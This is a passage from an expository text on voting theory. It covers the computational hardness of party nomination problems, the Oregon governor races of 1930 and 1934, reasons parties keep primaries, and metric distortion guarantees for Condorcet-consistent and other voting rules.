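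*Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaźmierowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that an equilibrium exists under plurality if there are at most three parties, preferences are single-peaked, and voters agree on the order of the parties from left to right, even if they disagree about where individual members stand. With four parties, there may be no equilibrium.

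Their introduction must also be wrong to say that equilibria can fail to exist for two parties when everyone has a position on a line. On a line, some candidate loses to nobody. That candidate's party can nominate them, and the other party can nominate someone who ties with them, or anyone if it has no such candidate. Neither party can then gain by changing its nominee.

In 2016, Faliszewski, Gourvès and colleagues, in *How Hard Is It for a Party to Nominate an Election Winner?*, asked two questions about elections where every party nominates one candidate. Can a party win if the other parties' nominations are favourable? And will a given nominee win whatever the others do? Under plurality, both questions are computationally hard, with no fast method known for large elections. Later work covers other rules:

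| Rule | Can the party win? | Is this nominee sure to win? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Hard | Hard |
| Borda | Hard | Fast |
| Copeland | Hard | Fast |
| Maximin | Hard | Fast |

The second question is hard under plurality because a voter supports nominee p only if nobody they rank higher is running. Suppose each of many parties must nominate one of two candidates. To take a voter's support away from p, at least one candidate they rank above p has to run. Doing this for many voters at once is like setting many variables to true or false so that every condition on a long list holds, which is a standard hard problem.

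Under maximin, p loses if even one rival w has a better worst result. To test for this, we can take each pair of a rival w and a candidate c who might give p a bad result, and check whether every remaining party has a candidate against whom w gets more votes than p gets against c. This is fast because we can check each party separately. The first question is harder because every rival must do worse than p, and each rival's worst result depends on all the other nominations.

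*Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* shows that the first question is already hard with three voters under Copeland's rule and four under maximin, even when each party has only two candidates. Under maximin with three or fewer voters, there is a fast method for answering it.

However, we can easily find out whether a party could have a Condorcet winner by checking, for each of its members, whether every other party has at least one candidate whom that member beats. The difficulty under Condorcet-consistent rules comes from elections in which no nominee beats all the others, because the axiom doesn't determine the winner there and the result also depends on the choice of rule. Cechlárová and Schlotter prove that the second question is hard for ranked pairs, even with 12 voters and at most two candidates per party.

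These results hardly limit real parties, because a computer can quickly check every combination of nominees. Two parties with ten candidates each have only 100 combinations, and six parties with four candidates each have 4,096. Lack of information is a larger obstacle, since the model assumes that parties know how every voter ranks every possible nominee.

### Oregon, 1934

A primary prevents vote-splitting only if the losers stay out of the general election. When Peter Zimmerman lost Oregon's Republican primary for governor in 1934, he ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 38.6% of the vote, against 31.6% for Zimmerman and 28.7% for the Republican nominee, Joe Dunne.

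Zimmerman got 8,596 more votes than Dunne, so the Republicans may have nominated the weaker candidate. But the totals don't show voters' second choices, so Zimmerman, Dunne or Martin could have been the Condorcet winner. If we ignore the minor candidates and assume everyone would still have voted, Zimmerman would have needed more than 62% of Dunne's voters to beat Martin in a two-way race, and Dunne would have needed almost 66% of Zimmerman's. Either share is plausible if party loyalty was strong, but Zimmerman had left the party's ticket, and some of his supporters may have preferred Martin to Dunne.

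Oregon's Republicans had also faced an independent in 1930. Their nominee, George Joseph, died before the election, and the party replaced him with Phil Metschan. Joseph's former law partner, Julius Meier, ran as an independent and won with 54.5% of the vote, while Metschan came third with 18.8%. Because Meier had more than half the first choices, any majority-consistent rule would have elected him.

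### Why parties keep primaries

Maine uses instant runoff in general elections for Congress but still holds party primaries, even though instant runoff is independent of clones. One reason is that candidates of the same party are rarely exact clones, so running two of them can lose the party the seat, as it did in Alaska. A party may want a single nominee, but that helps only if the nominee can win the general election.

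Parties also use primaries to decide who represents them. In 2014, David Brat, a little-known professor, beat Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, for a Republican nomination in Virginia. Party leaders would hardly have chosen Brat. Pierczyński and Szufa make a similar point about their invented Party A, which presents itself as democratic and so can't simply appoint Alice, even though she would win.

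If a party runs several candidates under a Condorcet-consistent rule, its opponents help decide which of them wins, as they did for John in the five-candidate election with Bernie and Ted. A closed primary leaves this choice to the party's supporters, who may accept a greater risk of losing the election in exchange. It also shortens the ballot, which matters when a party has as many candidates as California's Democrats had in 2026.

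Edward Foley, an American election-law scholar, has proposed a different kind of primary, which *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* describes. This primary would compare all the candidates head-to-head under a Condorcet-consistent rule and send the top two to the general election. Any Condorcet winner would reach the general election and win it, provided voters' preferences stayed the same. In Alaska, this would have elected Begich, although more of the voters who ranked a Republican first chose Palin.

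## How good the guaranteed winner is for the voters

In Alaska, more voters preferred Begich to each of his rivals, but the ballots don't show how strongly. Majority and Condorcet consistency depend only on the order of each voter's preferences, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Suppose 100 voters value three candidates as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Voters | a | b | c |
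|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | 510 | 900 | 490 |

Candidate a is the majority winner, so both axioms require a to win. But every voter finds b nearly as good as their favourite, and b's total welfare across voters is much higher than a's. Utilitarians, who judge a result by total welfare, would elect b.

### Can we add up voters' welfare?

The totals are meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of welfare for every voter. If a point were worth nine times as much to each of the 51 voters as to each of the others, a would have the highest total, with 4,590 to b's 4,572, even though the voters' rankings would be the same.

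The economist Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes this view along with Amartya Sen's reply that a planner who ranks outcomes by social welfare may be justified in using more information than people's rankings. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that we can compare voting rules without measuring anyone's real welfare, by assuming a set of utilities, applying every rule to it, and seeing how often each rule elects the candidate with the highest total. This is a fair way to test rules, but it can't show whether a particular majority winner was a bad choice.

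Asking voters for scores doesn't solve the problem, because they can exaggerate. If the 51 voters give b a score of 0 instead of 9, a wins with 510 points. The other 49 can't prevent this, since they can give any rival at most 490 points. Lehtinen found in simulations that strategic voting usually helps the candidate with the highest total, because broadly acceptable candidates attract strategic votes. Strategic voting can't help b here unless some of the majority abandon their favourite.

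We could instead assume that each voter's values add up to 1, so that everyone has the same total influence. A majority winner is then worth at least 1/m to more than half the voters, where m is the number of candidates, so no rival's total can be more than 2m times as high. A Condorcet winner has no such guarantee. In the earlier example where v beats three candidates who form a cycle, all three voters rank v second. If each voter gives nearly all their value to their favourite, v's total can be as close to zero as we like. Borda elects v too, and *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) reports that in this model there is no limit to how many times higher the best total can be than that of Borda's winner. Under plurality, the best total can be about m² times the winner's, and no rule without randomness can guarantee a ratio of a lower order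 of magnitude.

### Opinions as points in a space

Much better guarantees are possible if voters and candidates have positions in a space, as in the model Borodin and colleagues used to study primaries. *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, by Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, introduced this approach. The distance between a voter and a candidate measures how bad the candidate is for that voter, and voters rank nearer candidates higher. The space can have any number of dimensions, but distances must obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Every profile, including those that produce cycles, fits some arrangement of points.

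A rule's distortion, called metric distortion in this setting, is again the worst-case ratio of the winner's total cost to the lowest possible.

The opening table doesn't fit this model. If a voter's distance from a candidate is 10 minus the value in the table, the 51 voters are at distance 0 from a and 1 from b, so a and b are at most 1 apart. The other 49 voters are at distance 1 from b, so they can be at most 2 from a, but the table puts them at 10. If they were at 2, a's total distance would be 98 and b's would be 100, so a would be the better choice. Much of the utilitarian objection therefore disappears if we assume that the values correspond to distances.

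### Why a head-to-head winner costs at most three times as much

Suppose s of the n voters prefer x to y. Let D be the distance between x and y, and let C(x) and C(y) be their total costs.

1. For the s voters who prefer x, x costs no more than y. For anyone else, x costs at most D more than y, by the triangle inequality. So C(x) ≤ C(y) + (n − s)D.
2. For each voter who prefers x, the distances to x and y add up to at least D, and y is at least as far away as x. So y is at least D/2 away from each of these voters, which gives C(y) ≥ sD/2, or D ≤ 2C(y)/s.

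Combining the two gives

C(x) ≤ (2n/s − 1) × C(y).

If x wins the contest, s is more than n/2, so the factor is below 3. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so the winner's total cost is less than three times the lowest possible.

A larger majority gives a stronger guarantee. The factor is 2.33 if 60% of voters prefer x and 1.67 if 75% do. It changes gradually when that share is near one half, so a narrow win and a narrow defeat give similar guarantees. In Alaska, counting only voters who expressed a preference, Begich's cost was at most 2.81 times Peltola's, and Peltola's was at most 3.21 times his. In this model, the guarantee is therefore only a weak reason to prefer Begich, the Condorcet winner.

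A majority winner's average distance from the voters can be almost 3 times that of another candidate. Suppose half the voters are at 0 on a line and half are at 1, with candidate a at 0 and candidate b at 2. The voters at 1 are equally far from both candidates, so suppose they rank b first. The average distance is 1/2 for a and 3/2 for b. One more vote for b makes b the majority winner and, in a large electorate, hardly changes the ratio. So no majority-consistent rule can guarantee a factor below 3, even if it uses chance in elections without a majority winner.

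Without the extra vote, the candidates tie, and the positions could equally be reversed, so that a's total distance from the voters is three times b's. Any rule that doesn't use chance therefore risks a factor of 3. A coin toss would give an average factor of 2.

The example depends on b's supporters being almost indifferent. Ballots could also record whether a voter is at least about 2.4 times as far from one candidate as from the other. A suitably weighted majority vote would then reduce the factor for two candidates to about 1.83, according to a formula in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019). But voters could exaggerate this information too.

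### When there is no Condorcet winner

A member of the uncovered set may lose to the best candidate x, but then it beats someone who beats x. Applying the factor of 3 twice gives a limit of 9, but Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the true limit is 5.

Suppose w beats y and y beats x. If the number of voters is odd, we count every ballot twice. Let A be a group of half the voters, all of whom prefer w to y, and let B be a group of half the voters, all of whom prefer y to x.

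1. Pair each voter outside A with one in A. The voter outside A can reach w through x and then through their partner, and the partner is at least as close to w as to y. Summing over all voters, C(w) is at most C(x) plus twice the cost of y to A.
2. Voters in both A and B are at least as close to y as to x. Pair each remaining voter in A with one who is in B but not in A, and use the same kind of route. The cost of y to A is then at most the cost of x to A plus twice the cost of x to the voters in B but not in A.

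Together, these inequalities count each voter's distance to x at most five times, so C(w) ≤ 5C(x).

The Smith set gives no such constant limit. We can show this by adding c at −2 and d at 4 to the example on the line, along with one voter at distance 3 from every candidate:

| Voters | Position | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | a, c, b, d |
| 50 | 1 | b, a, d, c |
| 1 | Off the line | d, c, b, a |

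Where a voter is equally far from two candidates, we chose which one the voter ranks higher. Candidate b beats a, c beats b and d beats c, each by 51 to 50, while a beats d by 100 to 1, so all four are in the Smith set. The voters' total distance is 53 to a, 153 to b, 253 to c and 353 to d. As we add voters at 0 and 1, the ratios of the last three totals to a's approach 3, 5 and 7. If we add candidates at −4, 6, −6 and so on, each can join the cycle in the same way and raise the largest ratio by 2.

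The uncovered set excludes d, because d beats only c, and a beats both c and d. But it includes c, which shows that the limit of 5 for the uncovered set can't be improved. Maximin chooses between a and b.

In *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality*, Kempe (2019) proves that if l candidates form a chain in which each beats the next by a majority, the first candidate's total distance from the voters is at most 2l − 1 times the last's. Within a Smith set of k members, the factor is therefore at most 2k − 1, which is 5 for a three-candidate cycle. Ranked pairs and the Schulze rule always elect from the Smith set, yet Kempe shows that their worst factor grows with the square root of the number of candidates. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) explains that with at most four candidates, the worst factor for ranked pairs is 3.

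### The best possible guarantees

*Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) gave the first rule that achieves a factor of 3 in every election without using chance. Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler one, Plurality Veto. Each candidate starts with one point for each voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns removing one point from their least favorite of the candidates who still have points. The candidate who loses the last point wins.

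The proof pairs each voter v with a voter u who ranks first the candidate from whom v removes a point, using each u once. The eventual winner w still had points then, so v is at least as close to w as to u's favourite. For any candidate x, the distance from v to u's favourite is at most the sum of the distances from v to x, from x to u, and from u to their favourite. Since u is at least as close to their favourite as to x, v's distance to w is at most v's distance to x plus twice u's distance to x. Summing over all pairs gives C(w) ≤ 3C(x).

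Any candidate for whom such a pairing exists has the same guarantee. In the 15-voter profile where maximin elects a, which loses every head-to-head contest, a pairing exists for each of b, c and d. But the voters' total distance to a can be four times their total distance to any of the other three. This happens if b, c and d are all at one point, the nine voters who rank a last are there too, and the other six voters are halfway between that point and a. In this profile, the worst-case guarantee favors b, c and d over a, as do the Smith set and the mutual majority criterion.

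Plurality Veto isn't Condorcet-consistent, because a candidate that no voter ranks first, such as v in the example with three voters, can't win even if it beats every other candidate. We can make the rule Condorcet-consistent by first removing everyone outside the Smith set. By the proof above, the winner's total distance from the voters is then at most three times that of any other member of the set. It is less than three times that of any outsider, because every member beats every outsider.

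Condorcet consistency weakens the guarantee when voters are very close to their favourites, as when a committee chooses a chair from among its members. If each voter's distance to their favourite is zero, the proof for Plurality Veto gives a factor of 2, but *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* shows that the worst factor for every Condorcet-consistent rule still approaches 3 as the number of candidates grows.

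The following table gives the worst-case factors for m candidates and n voters:

| Rule | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda | 2m − 1 |
| Inverse plurality, three or more candidates | 2n − 1 |
| Instant runoff | Grows with m, but no faster than log m |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Grows like √m |
| Copeland | 5 |
| Plurality Veto | 3 |
| Best rule without chance that uses only head-to-head counts | Between 3.18 and 3.83 |
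| Best rule that may use chance | Between 2.113 and 2.125 |

Piotr Skowron and Edith Elkind proved the result for instant runoff. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) gives the range for head-to-head counts. This range means that no rule that uses only these counts, including maximin and Copeland, can match Plurality Veto in every election.

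For rules that use chance, the factor compares the winner's distance from the voters, averaged over the random draw, with the smallest possible distance. Electing a random voter's favourite gives a factor of 3 − 2/n, where n is the number of voters. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives a lottery with a factor of at most 2.1248, very close to the known lower limit of 2.1126. But any rule with a factor below 3 must sometimes give a majority winner a chance of losing. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows that a lottery between two well-chosen candidates can get below 3. The proven improvement is far too small to matter in practice, and no such lottery can guarantee a factor below 7/3.

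These results all concern the total distance between voters and the winner. If we judge candidates by their median distance from voters instead, Anshelevich and colleagues show that Copeland still has a factor of 5, and that no rule that avoids randomness can do better. With three or more candidates, plurality and Borda have no limit on this measure.

### A reason to prefer some members of a group

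Metric distortion can help choose between members of a winning group when the head-to-head results are lopsided. In the five-candidate election where 57% of voters prefer Bernie, John and Ted to the other two, instant runoff elects Ted, but John beats him by 81 to 19. John's total distance from the voters is therefore at most 1.47 times Ted's, while the same formula guarantees only that Ted's is at most 9.5 times John's.

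The formula is less useful when the contests are close. In the invented election with Adam, Alice and Bob, it limits Bob's cost to 3.08 times the lowest possible, Alice's to 3.17 times and Adam's to 3.35 times. These differences are too small to settle which of them should win, and because the figures are upper limits rather than actual costs, a candidate with a higher limit may still be the best choice.

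The comparison also relies on assumptions that the axioms don't need. Distances must have the same meaning for every voter, and qualities such as honesty or competence count only if we can represent them as distances. Cai and colleagues respond that a guarantee for every possible space is mainly evidence that a rule doesn't behave unreasonably, whether or not any particular space is realistic.

Total cost also gives opponents' costs the same weight as supporters'. This favours John, who beats Bernie because of the voters outside the 57%. If we counted only the costs of the 57%, the formula would give limits of 4.7 for Bernie, 5 for Ted and 5.3 for John.
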